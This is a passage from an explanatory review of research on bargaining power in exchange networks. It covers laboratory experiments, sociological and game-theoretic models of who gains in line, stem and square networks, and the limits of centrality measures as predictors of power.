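An example with two 24-point pools shows the effect. Suppose M must close deals with both X and Y to keep any points, and has already agreed to split the first pool evenly with X, which gives M 12. If the talks with Y fail, M loses those 12 points and gets nothing from Y. If M and Y instead agree on terms that benefit them equally compared with failure, Y gets 18 points and M gets 6, because the deal also lets M keep the 12 from X. M has two partners, as B does in the three-line, but needing both puts M at a disadvantage.

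Yamagishi, Gillmore and Cook studied positively connected and mixed networks in 1988. They argued that in positively connected networks power follows the local scarcity of a resource. If a café has plenty of customers but too few beans, the roaster has the better position, and if it has plenty of beans but too few customers, the customers do. In a mixed network, the café might have two competing roasters. Being able to choose between them would strengthen its position, but it would still need both beans and customers to make money.

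### Outside the laboratory

The experiments give good evidence that position causes unequal earnings, because the experimenter assigned people's positions, so they did not depend on skill or effort. They are much weaker evidence of how large the effect is in an actual market, because the participants are mostly students playing for modest sums. Their deals are also binding, whereas much everyday exchange consists of favors that may or may not be returned.

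The usual rules also block most of the ways Emerson described for weaker actors to reduce their disadvantage. A student at the end of the five-person line can't find a new partner, give the stronger party status or form a coalition. In 1984, Cook and Gillmore allowed coalitions in a three-person network. The two weaker actors tended to join forces against the stronger one, and more so when the imbalance was greater. The coalition and the stronger actor then divided the profits almost equally. Experiments without that option show what a position yields while the weaker side can't change the arrangement. In real life, the weaker side may not tolerate it for as long.

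Real networks may also have more links than the small ones in the laboratory. According to Neuhofer and colleagues, Willer, Marcel van Assen and Emanuelson found in 2012 that power decreases as a network becomes denser. This makes sense because every extra link gives somebody another alternative.

D'Exelle, Gutekunst and Riedl (2025), in *The Effect of Network Degree on Bargaining*, ran a bargaining experiment in 24 villages in Uganda. They mapped who traded with whom, had pairs of villagers bargain, and varied whether the bargainers learned each other's identity. The number of trading partners a villager had affected demands in the predicted direction when only one of the two knew the positions, but not when both did. It affected the chance of agreement and the earnings in both cases. They call this partial support. The finding that position in a real network was related to bargaining is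 encouraging, but people with many trading partners may differ in other ways from people with few.

Researchers have also begun to replace the students with language models. *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory* (2025) had model agents exchange resources in a simplified setting and found that they behaved as the sociologist George Homans, one of the founders of exchange theory, had proposed. It left direct comparison with human participants to later work. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had models bargain in pairs as buyers and sellers in a supply chain. Because a pair has no third party who could be left out of a deal, this tests how the models bargain but not how their position in a network affects what they get.

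The results still matter to anyone who wants to run the five-line with language models. When the agents could no longer send verbal messages with their offers, the buyer's share rose from 39.8% to 64.1% with GPT-4o-mini and from 41.9% to 51.3% with GPT-5-mini. Among students, B's advantage in the four-line was about 6% of the pool. A change in how the models communicate could easily hide an effect of that size, so an experimenter would have to keep the messages the same and test every model in every position.

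## Which sociological theory best predicts who gains?

From 1988 on, several groups of sociologists tried to calculate in advance who would gain in an exchange network. Leading theories came to agree on which positions have an advantage in almost every small network, but they disagreed about its size. Where advantages are small, a short formula based only on each position's chance of getting a deal gives the most accurate predictions in published comparisons.

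### Counting paths

Barry Markovsky, David Willer and Travis Patton proposed the Graph-theoretic Power Index in 1988. It is based on the idea that an actor gains from having partners, loses when those partners have other partners, and gains again when these rivals have alternative partners. The index therefore adds one for each path of odd length leading away from a position and subtracts one for each path of even length. *Automated Theoretical Analysis of Exchange Networks* (Lovaglia, Skvoretz and colleagues, 1996) explains that the index counts only non-intersecting paths, so two paths of the same length both count only if they share nothing except their starting point.

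In the three-line, A has one path of length 1 (to B) and one of length 2 (to C), so its value is 1 − 1 = 0. B has two paths of length 1, so its value is 2. In the four-line, A has one path each of lengths 1, 2 and 3, which gives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. B has two paths of length 1 and one of length 2, which gives 2 − 1 = 1. In the five-line, B has two paths of length 1 and one each of lengths 2 and 3, which gives 2 − 1 + 1 = 2. C has two paths of length 1 and two of length 2, which gives 2 − 2 = 0.

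| Network | Index values | Prediction | Observed, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-line | 0, 2, 0 | B takes nearly everything | B gets about 23 |
| Four-line | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Even splits | B gets 13.58 from A |
| Five-line | 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 | B and D take nearly everything | B and D get 17.5 in the first deal of a round |

The index correctly puts C at a disadvantage in the five-line, but it wrongly ties A and B in the four-line. Under the 1988 rules, an actor earns more than its partner only if its index value is higher, so the tie predicts an even split. Emanuelson found that B averaged 13.58 points over eight sessions. A can be left without a deal but B can't, and the path count misses this difference because B's extra partner is canceled out by that partner's other partner.

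The index also ranks positions without estimating how much each one earns. It gives the same pattern of 2s and 0s to the three-line and five-line networks, although Borch and Girard report that the advantaged positions' earnings differ by more than five points between the two.

In 1995, the sociologist Noah Friedkin noticed another problem, a network of five positions that the index could not classify. B has three partners, A and two actors called C, and both Cs also have D as a partner. Under the 1988 rules, people who have no weaker partner seek the least powerful one available. Both Cs would then prefer D to B, which splits the network into a pair (A and B) and a line of three with D in the middle. When the index is recalculated after the split, D is stronger than B, so the Cs prefer B. The next calculation makes them prefer D again, and the cycle repeats forever.

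Lovaglia and colleagues fixed this case by assuming that people with only stronger partners don't care how much stronger each one is. They soon found other networks that caused problems, and the repaired procedure needed seven rules. Borch and Girard use a much simpler test. They check whether any sequence of deals among the others could leave a position without a partner.

### The chance of getting a deal

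In 1993, Markovsky and four colleagues added a second step for networks where the path count shows no strong advantage. This step calculates how often each position would get a deal if nobody preferred one partner to another.

In the four-line, A can approach only B, while B approaches A and C equally often. B and C deal with each other only if both choose to, which happens in ½ × ½ = ¼ of rounds. In the other rounds, A and D both find partners. A and D therefore have a 75% chance of a deal, while B and C have a 100% chance, which correctly breaks the tie in favor of B and C.

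In the stem, B approaches each of its three partners a third of the time. If everyone chooses again whenever no two people choose each other, A gets a deal in 60% of rounds, C and D in 80%, and B in all of them. A is worse off than the end position of the four-line because its only partner has two other possible partners.

These chances don't predict payoffs without a theory of how people bargain. The end positions in the five-line have a 69% chance of a deal in each round, not much below the 75% in the four-line, yet the advantaged positions earn far more in the five-line.

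### Willer's resistance equation

Willer's group took that theory from Elementary Theory, his general account of social structure. *An Elementary Theory of Social Structure* defines an actor's resistance to a proposed deal as a ratio:

resistance = (best hope − payoff) / (payoff − payoff if talks fail)

An actor's resistance to an offer is how much more it could hope to get, divided by how much it would lose by walking away. Two bargainers should agree where their resistances are equal. If both hope for 23 of the 24 points and both get nothing when talks fail, they should settle on 12 each.

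In 1995, Lovaglia, Skvoretz, Willer and Markovsky added each actor's chance of making a deal to this equation. They set an actor's failure payoff at half the pool times that chance, and its best hope at half a pool more than the failure payoff. In the four-line, A has a failure payoff of 12 × 0.75 = 9 and a best hope of 21. B's figures are 12 and 24. If B gets 13.5 and A gets 10.5, each has a resistance of 10.5 ÷ 1.5 = 7. The predicted payoff for B is therefore 13.5, close to the observed 13.58.

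An actor's predicted share simplifies to 12 points plus 6 times the difference between its own chance of a deal and its partner's. For B dealing with A in the stem network, that is 12 + 6 × 0.4 = 14.4 points, and the observed average was 14.41.

The 9 points in the equation look odd as A's outside option, because A has no partner except B and gets nothing if their talks fail. They are better understood as a guess that people who usually get a deal bargain as if they would lose little without one. That may be true, but using half the pool as the scale is an assumption about behavior and doesn't follow from the network.

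The shortcut also can't predict strong power. Since the two chances differ by less than 1, it always gives less than 18 points. For B in the three-line it gives 15, about 8 points too few. Networks therefore have to be classified first, because the shortcut works only for weak-power ones. In strong-power networks, Elementary Theory assumes that rivals keep improving their offers, which raises the advantaged actor's failure payoff until almost nothing remains for the others.

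### Other kinds of connection

Elementary Theory covers more than competition for a partner. It describes an actor's situation with three numbers: how many partners it has (N), the most deals it can benefit from (M), and the fewest deals it needs before it benefits at all (Q). Exclusion occurs when N is larger than M, as for B in the four-line, who has two partners but can benefit from only one deal. Inclusion occurs when Q is larger than 1, as for a film director who needs all three actors on a list to make the film.

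If the director needs two actors and can hire only two of the three, the actors compete for the parts, and the theory predicts terms as lopsided as under exclusion alone. If the director needs two but can hire all three, it predicts even terms. In both cases, needing two actors doesn't weaken the director's position, because there is a spare candidate.

Ordering is a variant of inclusion in which deals must happen in a fixed sequence. An actor is weakest in the first deal, because all its later profit depends on making that deal. For example, students pay tuition for years to qualify for certain jobs. Under ordinary inclusion, an actor is instead weakest in its last deal, when it could lose what it has already gained.

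Suppose a client expects to make 12 points later, but only after agreeing with a gatekeeper on how to split 24 points. If the client loses those 12 points when they fail to agree, and both sides hope for all 24, equal resistance gives the gatekeeper 14.4 and the client 9.6. A rule that equalizes their gains from agreeing gives the gatekeeper 18 and the client 6. Once the failure payoffs are fixed, the two rules make the same prediction for the four-line, so experiments on that network can't show which is right. The experiment in *Inclusion and ordering* combined the two conditions and found stronger effects than Willer's theory had predicted.

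### Friedkin's expected values

Friedkin's expected value model, published in 1992, predicts a position's payoff by averaging what it would get across the possible outcomes of a round, weighted by how likely each outcome is. The model lets these probabilities change. In the 1995 version that Borch and Girard describe, people are more likely to deal with the partner who offers them the most. The model recalculates the payoffs from the probabilities, and the probabilities from the payoffs, until neither changes.

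Here is a simplified version of one step in Friedkin's model. Suppose B in the four-line can get 14 points from A and 12 from C. If B chooses in proportion to these amounts, it approaches A 14/26 of the time, or 54%, and C 46%. C chooses between D and B in the same way. B and C then deal with each other in 0.46 × 0.46 = 21% of rounds instead of 25%. A gets a deal worth 10 points in the other 79%, so its expected value is 7.9 points a round, and B's is 13.6. The full model would then recalculate the payoffs.

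A therefore gets deals more often by making concessions, an effect the no-preference assumption leaves out. The two approaches also make different predictions about who deals with whom. In the five-line, Friedkin's model predicts that the end positions deal in 71% of rounds and the middle one in 58%. Without preferences, the figures are 69% and 62%. An experimenter can check these predictions by counting deals, though telling 58% from 62% would take many rounds.

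### The theories compete

John Skvoretz and Willer ran the first direct comparison in 1993, testing the expected value model, their own exchange-resistance theory, and two solutions related to game theory, the core and equal dependence. According to Neuhofer and colleagues, exchange-resistance theory predicted the results best. Equal dependence gives each pair equally good alternatives outside their deal. Wolfram's *The Power-Dependence Solution to Five Exchange Networks* shows that B would then get 16 points in the four-line, well above what B earns in experiments.

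The 1995 paper that linked resistance to the chance of a deal also proposed a version that accounts for how many partners each actor has. Lovaglia and colleagues thought that people who can't work out the whole network might judge their strength by this number, so they multiplied each actor's failure payoff by its share of the pair's ties. In the four-line, A has one tie and B has two, so B's failure payoff becomes 12 × ⅔ = 8 and A's becomes 9 × ⅓ = 3. The prediction for B rises from 13.5 to 14.5. This degree version (GPI-RD) fitted their data better than the basic version (GPI-R) and the theories from the 1993 test.

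Peter Burke's 1997 comparison of eight models did not support that result. The average error was 1.6 points for the basic version and 2.1 for the degree version. In 1999, Lovaglia and Willer tried squaring the chances of a deal, because the basic version had predicted too little for advantaged positions in the 1995 data. The squared version did about as well as the degree version.

Emanuelson then collected more data on the four-line and the stem and added five networks that nobody had used in such a test. Her twelve averages cover eight weak-power networks.

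| Version | B with A, four-line | B with A, stem | Average error over all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 13.58 | 14.41 | |
| Basic | 13.5 | 14.4 | 0.45 |
| Degree | 14.5 | 15.6 | 1.09 |
| Squared | 14.6 | 15.8 | 1.18 |
| Always 12 | 12 | 12 | 1.60 |

These errors are unweighted averages. When Emanuelson weighted each error by how often the deal should happen, the errors for the three versions were 0.49, 1.11 and 1.19. The basic version's predictions did not differ significantly from eight of the twelve averages, compared with three for each of the other versions. An even split would have predicted three of the twelve averages more accurately than the degree version did.

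She also directly tested the idea about counting partners. Three of her networks contain two advantaged positions that should always get a deal but differ in their share of the ties. The position with the larger share of ties earned significantly more in only one of the three (13.72 points against 12.91). The degree and squared versions were probably fitted too closely to the few networks available in the 1990s.

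The basic version's near-perfect result for the stem also calls for caution. The 44 averages behind the figure of 14.41 had a standard deviation of 2.74 points, so an error of 0.01 is partly luck. The basic version also did badly on a network in which the two advantaged actors may each close two deals. It predicted that they would earn 13.3 points, but they earned 15.29. Emanuelson argued that this was a poor test because once those two actors have dealt with each other, the rest of the network splits into two strong-power networks. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that the formula can't predict the results for such networks.

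In 2008, Willer and Emanuelson compared ten theories. Neuhofer and colleagues report that the basic version came first and equal dependence ninth. The comparison relied heavily on the same experiments as Emanuelson's earlier one, so it wasn't an independent confirmation. Willer also co-authored the 1993, 1995 and 2008 comparisons and commented on Emanuelson's 2005 paper. All four favored a theory from his own group. Anyone can recompute the predictions, though, and two of the losing versions came from the same group, so his involvement doesn't make the results wrong. Burke's test also supports ranking the basic version above the degree version.

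### Where the theories still disagree

*Exchange Networks* surveyed 142,660 small networks and compared how simplified versions of power-dependence theory and exchange-resistance theory classified each one as equal, weak or strong power. The classifications differed for only 301 networks, so an experimenter who picks a network at random will almost never find one where they differ. Lovaglia and colleagues had suggested in 1996 that a computer should generate every possible network and search for these differences, because finding a good test case by hand had taken years.

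Some disagreements are about definitions. Lovaglia and colleagues classified the seven-line as a strong-power network, while Borch and Girard call it a weak-power one. Emanuelson quotes a definition under which disadvantaged positions in a strong-power network must have only fully protected partners. The seven-line doesn't meet this definition because the actor in the middle is occasionally excluded. Its protected positions earned 16.4 points in the first deal of a round, between the usual results for weak and strong power. So a wrong prediction for the seven-line could count against a theory or fall outside its scope, depending on the definition.

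A more basic difficulty is that B's and C's advantage depends on the order of deals. Once A and B have made a deal in the four-line, C and D can deal only with each other, so C no longer has an advantage. The same happens to B when C and D deal first. Borch and Girard found that B or C averaged 14.1 points in the first deal of a round but only 12.5 in a deal between the two people who remained. This 1.6-point gap is larger than the difference between any two of the resistance formulas' predictions for the four-line. A formula that predicts one number for both deals can match the overall average but be wrong about each. In 2008, Vincent Buskens and Arnout van de Rijt proposed a version of power-dependence theory that takes this order into account and assumes that people anticipate the advantage they might lose.

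Most of these theories are also hard to apply outside the laboratory. Calculating the chance of a deal means going through every possible combination and sequence of deals, and Emanuelson put the practical limit for this at about 15 positions. Willer, Marcel van Assen and Emanuelson later developed a way to cut large networks into smaller pieces and analyze each separately. According to Neuhofer and colleagues, this method seems to work only where links are sparse.

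## How do game theory and computer science divide the gains?

Sociologists' formulas for exchange networks rest partly on guesses about how people behave. Economists asked instead which divisions could last if everybody were always looking for a better deal. In the three-line and the five-line, a division could last only if the strong positions took all 24 points. In the four-line and the stem, many divisions could last, and economists and computer scientists have proposed several rules for choosing among them.

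### Two people and one pool

Self-interest alone doesn't determine the terms of a bargain between two people who have nobody else to deal with. In *The Effects of Externalities on Partner Choice and Payoffs in Exchange Networks*, Dijkstra (2007) traces this problem to Francis Edgeworth, who in 1881 could specify only a range for those terms.

The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution in 1950. Suppose A and B can share 24 points, but would get dA and dB elsewhere if their talks failed. If each of them values every point equally, the Nash bargaining solution is:

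A's payoff = dA + ½ × (24 − dA − dB)

B's payoff = dB + ½ × (24 − dA − dB)

Each partner gets the value of their own outside option plus half of what remains. If A and B are dividing 24 points, and B could get 8 elsewhere while A could get nothing, then 16 points remain, so B gets 8 + 8 = 16 and A gets 8.

Nash took the outside options as given. In the four-line, B's outside option is a deal with C, and what C would accept depends on what C gets from D. The outside options and the payoffs therefore have to be worked out together.

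### Deals that no pair could improve on

A set of deals is a stable outcome if no two linked people could both earn more by dealing with each other instead. In the 24-point game, any two linked people must therefore earn at least 24 points between them. If B earned 13 and C earned 9, they could leave their partners, make a deal and share the extra 2 points.

In the three-line, suppose A and B make a deal and C gets nothing. C would accept almost any offer from B, so the outcome is stable only if B earns 24. In the five-line, suppose E is left out. D must then earn 24, which leaves D's partner C with nothing. C would also accept almost any offer from B, so B must earn 24 too.

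The four-line is less constrained. B and C can't deal with each other in a stable outcome, because A and D would then have nothing, so B and C would each need 24 points from a single pool. The deals must be A–B and C–D, and the only other requirement is that B and C earn at least 24 together. If B and C earn the same amount, each can get anything from 12 to 24. If they earn different amounts, B can even get nothing while C gets 24.

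In the stem, C and D share 24 points, so one of them has at most 12. That person's points and B's must add up to at least 24, so B gets at least 12 and possibly all 24.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik developed this theory for markets of buyers and sellers in 1972, and Bienenstock and Bonacich applied it to exchange networks in 1992. They used the core, the set of outcomes in which no group of any size could earn more by dealing only among themselves. *The cooperative game theory foundations of network bargaining games* (Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2010) explains that under the one-deal rule the core contains exactly the stable outcomes. A group can earn points only through deals between pairs, so it is enough to check whether any pair could earn more by dealing with each other.

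### Balance as equal dependence

A balanced outcome is a stable outcome in which every pair follows Nash's rule, with outside options set by the rest of the network. B's outside option is what B could keep after offering C as much as C already earns.

Suppose B and C in the four-line each earn b points. To win C over, B would have to give C b points and could keep 24 − b. A has no outside option, so b points remain for A and B to split equally:

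b = (24 − b) + ½b

The solution is b = 16. B and C get 16 points each, and A and D get 8.

In the stem, C and D are equally well placed and get 12 each. B would have to offer one of them 12 and would keep the other 12, which is B's outside option. A and B split the remaining 12 points of their deal equally, so B gets 18 and A gets 6.

Karen Cook and Toshio Yamagishi arrived at the same outcomes in 1992 by extending Emerson's theory. They looked for the terms at which two partners depend on each other equally, meaning both would lose the same amount if their deal failed. In the four-line, A would lose 8 points and B would also lose 8, falling from 16 to 8. This is equivalent to Nash's rule, which gives both people the same amount on top of their outside options. The economist Sharon Rochford had already defined equivalent allocations for buyers and sellers in 1984.

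Emerson expected people in unequal relations to restore balance through changes such as finding new partners or forming coalitions. In equal dependence theory, the terms of the deal restore it. Worse terms for A leave A with less to lose and so less dependent on B, while better terms for B make B more dependent on A. The two can end up equally dependent on each other while B earns twice as much as A. Anyone who measured only their dependence after the deal would find no power advantage, even though B's position had produced the unequal terms.

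Bateni and colleagues extended balance to markets where people on one side may close several deals. If B in the three-line may close two deals, B gets only 12 points from each under balance.

A network can have more than one balanced outcome. Suppose two buyers and two sellers form a square, with each buyer linked to both sellers. If each seller earns 20 points and each buyer earns 4, each seller could also get 20 from the other buyer, and each buyer could get 4 from the other seller. No pair has anything left to split beyond what its members could get elsewhere, so the outcome is balanced. Any other division that gives both sellers the same amount is also balanced.

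Bateni and colleagues preferred the nucleolus, which always gives one answer. A group's surplus is what it earns beyond what it could earn alone, and the nucleolus makes the smallest surplus as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. In the square, everybody gets 12. *Computing the Nucleolus of Weighted Cooperative Matching Games in Polynomial Time* (2018) gives a method for finding the nucleolus under the one-deal rule. "Polynomial time" means that the method's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

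### Is the threat to leave credible?

Nash's rule raises B's payoff because of an outside option B may not intend to use. B could get 8 points from C but would get 12 from an even split with A, so A seems to have no reason to offer B more than half.

Under a rival rule, the two partners split the pool evenly unless one has an outside option worth more than half, which the other then has to match. The economists Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton tested this rule against Nash's in 1989 and found that it described their participants' bargains better.

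If everyone in the four-line gets 12 points, B can get no more than 12 from C, so B has no reason to leave A. The same is true in the stem, so the rival rule gives B 12 points in both networks. It still gives the strong positions all 24 in the three-line and the five-line, because someone with nothing is always willing to replace a strong position's current partner.

*Convergence of Local Dynamics to Balanced Outcomes in Exchange Networks* describes balance as fitting experimental data quite well, but the four-line and the stem are poor examples of this. B's averages of 13.58 and 14.41 in Emanuelson's data are closer to 12 than to the balanced predictions of 16 and 18. However, a rule that predicts 12 fails to capture B's advantage, which is what makes these networks interesting.

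*Credible Nash Bargaining Solution for Bilateral Trading Networks* also predicts an even split in the four-line, but for a different reason. In its model, if B broke off with A, then B, C and D would form a three-line with C in the middle, and B would compete with D for C. B's only stable payoff in that network is zero. The balanced calculation gave B an outside option of 8 because it assumed that C would still accept 16 after B had lost its other partner. If A and B both realize they would get nothing elsewhere, they split the pool evenly.

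This argument is convincing for the four-line but runs into a problem in the three-line. If B breaks off with A there, only B and C remain, and they would presumably split their pool evenly. B's outside option would then be 12 and Nash's rule would give B 18, which isn't stable because C has nothing and would undercut A. The paper avoids this by letting A and B expect any stable division between B and C, including one where B takes everything. It argues that pressure from C would lead them to expect that division. That seems plausible, but the prediction that B gets 24 then comes mostly from the stability requirement and very little from the new account of outside options.

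The solution also applies only to networks of buyers and sellers. It doesn't cover the stem, because B, C and D are all linked to one another and can't be divided into buyers and sellers.

### When a stable outcome exists

Three people who can all deal with one another, but with no one else, have no stable outcome. Stability would require each pair to have at least 24 points between them, so the three would need at least 36 in total, but they can make only one deal, worth 24. Whoever has nothing can always offer one of the others a better deal.

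Jon Kleinberg and Éva Tardos proved in 2008 that a network has a balanced outcome exactly when it has a stable one. Every network of buyers and sellers has both. Other networks can be tested by imagining that deals can be split into halves, since a stable outcome exists only if splitting them can't raise the total value. The triangle fails this test because three half-deals would be worth 36 points, compared with 24 for one whole deal. The stem passes because four people can't make more than two deals' worth of exchange, and A–B and C–D already achieve that.

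Kleinberg and Tardos also used a standard way of sorting the actors in a network into three groups, called the Edmonds–Gallai decomposition. It starts from all the ways to make as many deals as possible:

- Under-demanded actors are left out in at least one of these ways.
- Over-demanded actors always have a deal and are linked to someone under-demanded.
- Perfectly matched actors are all the rest.

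If all deals are worth the same and a stable outcome exists, the under-demanded actors get nothing and the over-demanded actors get everything. In the five-line, A, C and E are under-demanded, while B and D are over-demanded. Everyone in the four-line and the stem is perfectly matched, so actors have something left to bargain over only in those two networks. In these examples, the decomposition reproduces the sociologists' distinction between strong and weak power without counting paths.

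It also gives a clear answer for the seven-line, whose classification sociologists disagreed on. At most three deals are possible, and whenever three are made, the second, fourth and sixth actors are all included, so these actors should take everything. But if the second actor deals with the third and the fifth deals with the sixth, the fourth has no partner. This outcome is unstable because only two deals are made when three are possible, though real bargainers can easily reach it. This may help explain why protected positions in the seven-line earned only 16.4 points in the first deal of a round.

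*Bargaining Dynamics in Exchange Networks* (Draief and Vojnović, 2012) describes how Kleinberg and Tardos compute a balanced outcome. The procedure first finds the most valuable set of deals. It then makes the smallest margin as large as possible, where an actor's margin is their payoff minus their outside option. Once some actors' margins can't be raised any further, it fixes those actors' payoffs and repeats the step for everyone else.

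At an even split in the four-line, A's margin is 12 and B's is 0. Raising the payoffs of B and C together increases B's margin and reduces A's, until both margins are 8 when B gets 16. In larger networks, the procedure fixes the payoffs of a group of actors at the same time, and each group forms a path, a ring, a ring with a tail, or two rings joined by their tails. The procedure takes at most as many steps as there are actors and runs in polynomial time.

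### Can bargainers get there on their own?

A student in a laboratory can't run this procedure, because it requires knowledge of the whole network. *Convergence of Local Dynamics to Balanced Outcomes in Exchange Networks* studies a simpler process proposed by Rochford, and also by Cook and Yamagishi. This process takes as given who deals with whom, and one pair at a time applies Nash's rule using its current outside options.

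Suppose both pairs in the four-line start with an even split. B could get 12 from C, so A and B revise their deal to give B 18. C could now get only 6 from B, so C and D revise theirs to give C 15. B's outside option falls to 9, and B's payoff falls to 16.5. The next revisions give C 15.75 and B 16.125. Each revision halves the payoff's distance from 16.

The paper proved that this process always approaches a balanced outcome if one exists for the given pairs, but its upper bound on the time this takes grew exponentially with the size of the network. Draief and Vojnović showed that the time grows only with the square of the number of pairs on the paths, rings and tailed rings that appear in Kleinberg and Tardos's procedure.

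Fixing the pairs before the bargaining starts is still odd, since people already committed to a partner can't threaten to leave. *Fast Convergence of Natural Bargaining Dynamics in Exchange Networks* (Kanoria, Bayati and colleagues, 2010) removed this assumption. In its process, everyone tells each neighbor how much they could currently get elsewhere. The neighbor offers that amount plus half of whatever remains, and everyone then adjusts their estimates partway toward the offers they receive.

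Kanoria and colleagues proved that the estimates become consistent with the offers at a speed that doesn't depend on the network's size. If people move their estimates halfway each time, 128 rounds of messages are enough to bring every gap between estimates and offers within a tenth of the largest pool's value. This is a worst-case guarantee, and many networks may need far fewer rounds.

Settling who deals with whom can take longer. The guaranteed time limit depends on the size of the network and on how much better the best set of deals is than the next best. In the three-line, the two possible deals are equally good, so the process can determine that B takes everything without determining whether B's partner is A or C.

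These results show that people with only local information could reach a balanced outcome, but not that they do in practice. For example, the process assumes that everyone reports their alternatives honestly, although a bargainer could gain by exaggerating them. Kanoria and colleagues called it an open question whether balanced outcomes describe real bargaining.

### Taking turns and waiting

Other economists specify who can make an offer and when, then work out what rational players would do. Margarida Corominas-Bosch published such a model for networks of buyers and sellers in 2004. Sellers make offers, buyers accept or refuse, and then buyers make offers to sellers. The pool loses value with every delay.

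She showed that any such network can be divided into parts, plus some extra links that don't affect the result. In parts where sellers outnumber the buyers they can reach, the buyers take all the gains, and vice versa. In the remaining parts, the two sides split the gains almost evenly. The four-line is one of these even cases. If B offers A very little, A can refuse, because C can trade with D, who has no other partner, and so has no reason to make B a generous offer. B eventually has to offer A more.

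In *Bargaining in Stationary Networks*, Manea (2011) models a continuing market in which newcomers replace any two people who make a deal and leave. Manea identifies a set of actors who have no links among themselves and the fewest partners relative to their number. If everyone is very patient, this set and its partners divide each pool according to that ratio. If no set has fewer partners than members, everyone gets half.

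In the three-line, A and C share one partner, so B gets two-thirds of the pool, or 16 points. In the five-line, A, C and E share two partners, so B and D each get three-fifths, or 14.4 points. The table gives B's predicted points in a deal with A, assuming that B and C do equally well in the four-line.

| Network | Stable | Balanced | Outside option counts only above an even split | Manea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
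| Three-line | 24 | 24 | 24 | 16 |
| Four-line | 12 to 24 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| Five-line | 24 | 24 | 24 | 14.4 |
| Stem | 12 to 24 | 18 | 12 | 12 |

Strong positions get less in Manea's model because a weak actor who misses a deal today can make one with the next person who takes B's place. A patient actor loses almost nothing by waiting. In the usual laboratory game, someone who misses a deal loses that round's points for good. A fish seller with no refrigerator is like a player in the laboratory game, while a homeowner who doesn't need to move is closer to the actors in Manea's model.

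### What happened when people played

*Bargaining and Network Structure* (Charness, Corominas-Bosch and Frechette, 2005) tested the 2004 model with 105 participants in Barcelona. Each session had seven people, who began in two separate networks. One was a three-line with two sellers competing for one buyer. The other had two sellers and two buyers, connected as either a square or a four-line. Participants bargained over how to split 2,500 units in the first round, and the amount fell by 100 in each later round. Anyone who never made a deal received 200.

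After four games, the researchers added one link between the two networks. In some sessions it connected the buyer in the three-line to a seller in the other network. This should have changed nothing, because that buyer already had two sellers competing for a deal. In other sessions it connected one of the competing sellers to a buyer in the other network. All four sellers were then competing for three buyers, so every buyer should have been able to take nearly everything.

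The position of the new link mattered a great deal. In the four-person network, the two sellers averaged 1,286 and 1,211 in first-round deals without the link that spread the competition, but only 855 and 754 with it. The two buyers' averages rose from 1,188 and 1,255 to 1,464 and 1,418. Three of these four people had neither gained nor lost a partner, so the results are good evidence for the model's main idea, that competition can spread through a network to people who aren't directly involved in the change.

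However, the amounts were far from the predictions, which were that sellers' payoffs would fall to 200 and buyers' would rise to 2,300. Charness and colleagues rejected nine of the eleven exact payoff predictions they tested. They found that people's willingness to accept an offer depended on what others in the same position had received earlier, which would slow any move toward an extreme division.

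For their four-line, the model predicts almost equal payoffs, but before the new link was added, the people in the middle averaged roughly 1,290 and those at the ends roughly 1,110. Sociologists had found the same small advantage using different rules and a different way of bargaining. Charness and colleagues suggested that having only one possible partner may make people nervous.

The 36-person games of Chakraborty and colleagues also test the prediction that stable outcomes always include the most valuable set of deals. Under the one-deal rule, when all deals are worth the same, this means as many deals as possible. People rarely managed this. They left 7.9% of the money unclaimed, about the same share as a computer program that closed available deals at random.

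The participants chose partners better than this comparison suggests. When the researchers used the program to close the deals people had left open, the combined result was better than the program's own in every scenario.

How often people failed to agree also depended on what they knew about costs. In the first half of the earlier session without deal limits, everyone knew that closing a deal cost nothing, and people closed between 72% and 85% of the possible deals, depending on the network. In the second half, closing a deal could carry a cost known only to the person paying it. In a few of these games, the researchers set every cost to zero without announcing it, and people closed between 93% and 97% of the possible deals. The money at stake was the same, so a theory based only on payoffs and outside options can't easily explain the difference. People may be less willing to refuse a deal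 when they can't tell how much their partner is making.

Even people who are eager to agree may make the wrong deals. In *Commitment and (In)Efficiency*, Agranov and Elliott (2016) found extensive efficiency losses in an experiment on matching markets and traced them to changes in bargaining positions as people make deals and leave. Efficiency improved significantly when participants could back out of agreements. The definition of a stable outcome assumes that everyone's alternatives remain open until all deals are settled, but each binding deal removes two people whom others might have needed.

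## Can power be read from a position's centrality?

Cook and colleagues admitted in 1983 that power-dependence theory was cumbersome to apply to complex networks. Centrality measures, which use the network's structure to calculate how prominent each position is, are much easier to apply. Researchers often assume that the most central actor is also the most powerful. That can be a fair guess when actors pass things along to each other, but it can identify the wrong position as the most powerful when one deal rules out another.

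### Four kinds of centrality

Research on centrality began with communication. Freeman (1978), in *Centrality in Social Networks*, recounts how a laboratory at MIT studied small groups in the late 1940s and concluded that centrality was related to how efficiently they solved problems and whom the members saw as leaders. Many measures followed, some of which Freeman found impossible to interpret. He reduced them to degree, closeness and betweenness. Eigenvector centrality, which the sociologist Phillip Bonacich proposed in 1972, is the other common one. Each assumes a different kind of flow, as *Exploring Information Centrality for Intrusion Detection in Large Networks* (2019) explains:

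- Degree centrality is the number of ties an actor has. It suits anything that goes directly from an actor to all its contacts at once.
- Closeness centrality is high when an actor is only a few steps from everyone else. It assumes that a flow is equally likely to start anywhere and takes the shortest route.
- Betweenness centrality counts the pairs of other actors whose shortest route runs through this actor. It assumes that traffic has a destination and knows the best way there.
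- Eigenvector centrality makes an actor's score proportional to the sum of its neighbors' scores. It suits influence, which can spread along every tie and come back again.

In the five-line, the scores are:

| Measure | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Closeness (4 divided by total distance) | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Betweenness | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
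| Eigenvector (highest score set to 1) | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

C ranks first on three measures and ties for first on degree, but B and D earned the most in the laboratory. This mismatch does not appear in the three-line, where the middle actor earns the most and also ranks first on Freeman's three measures, as the center of a star always does.

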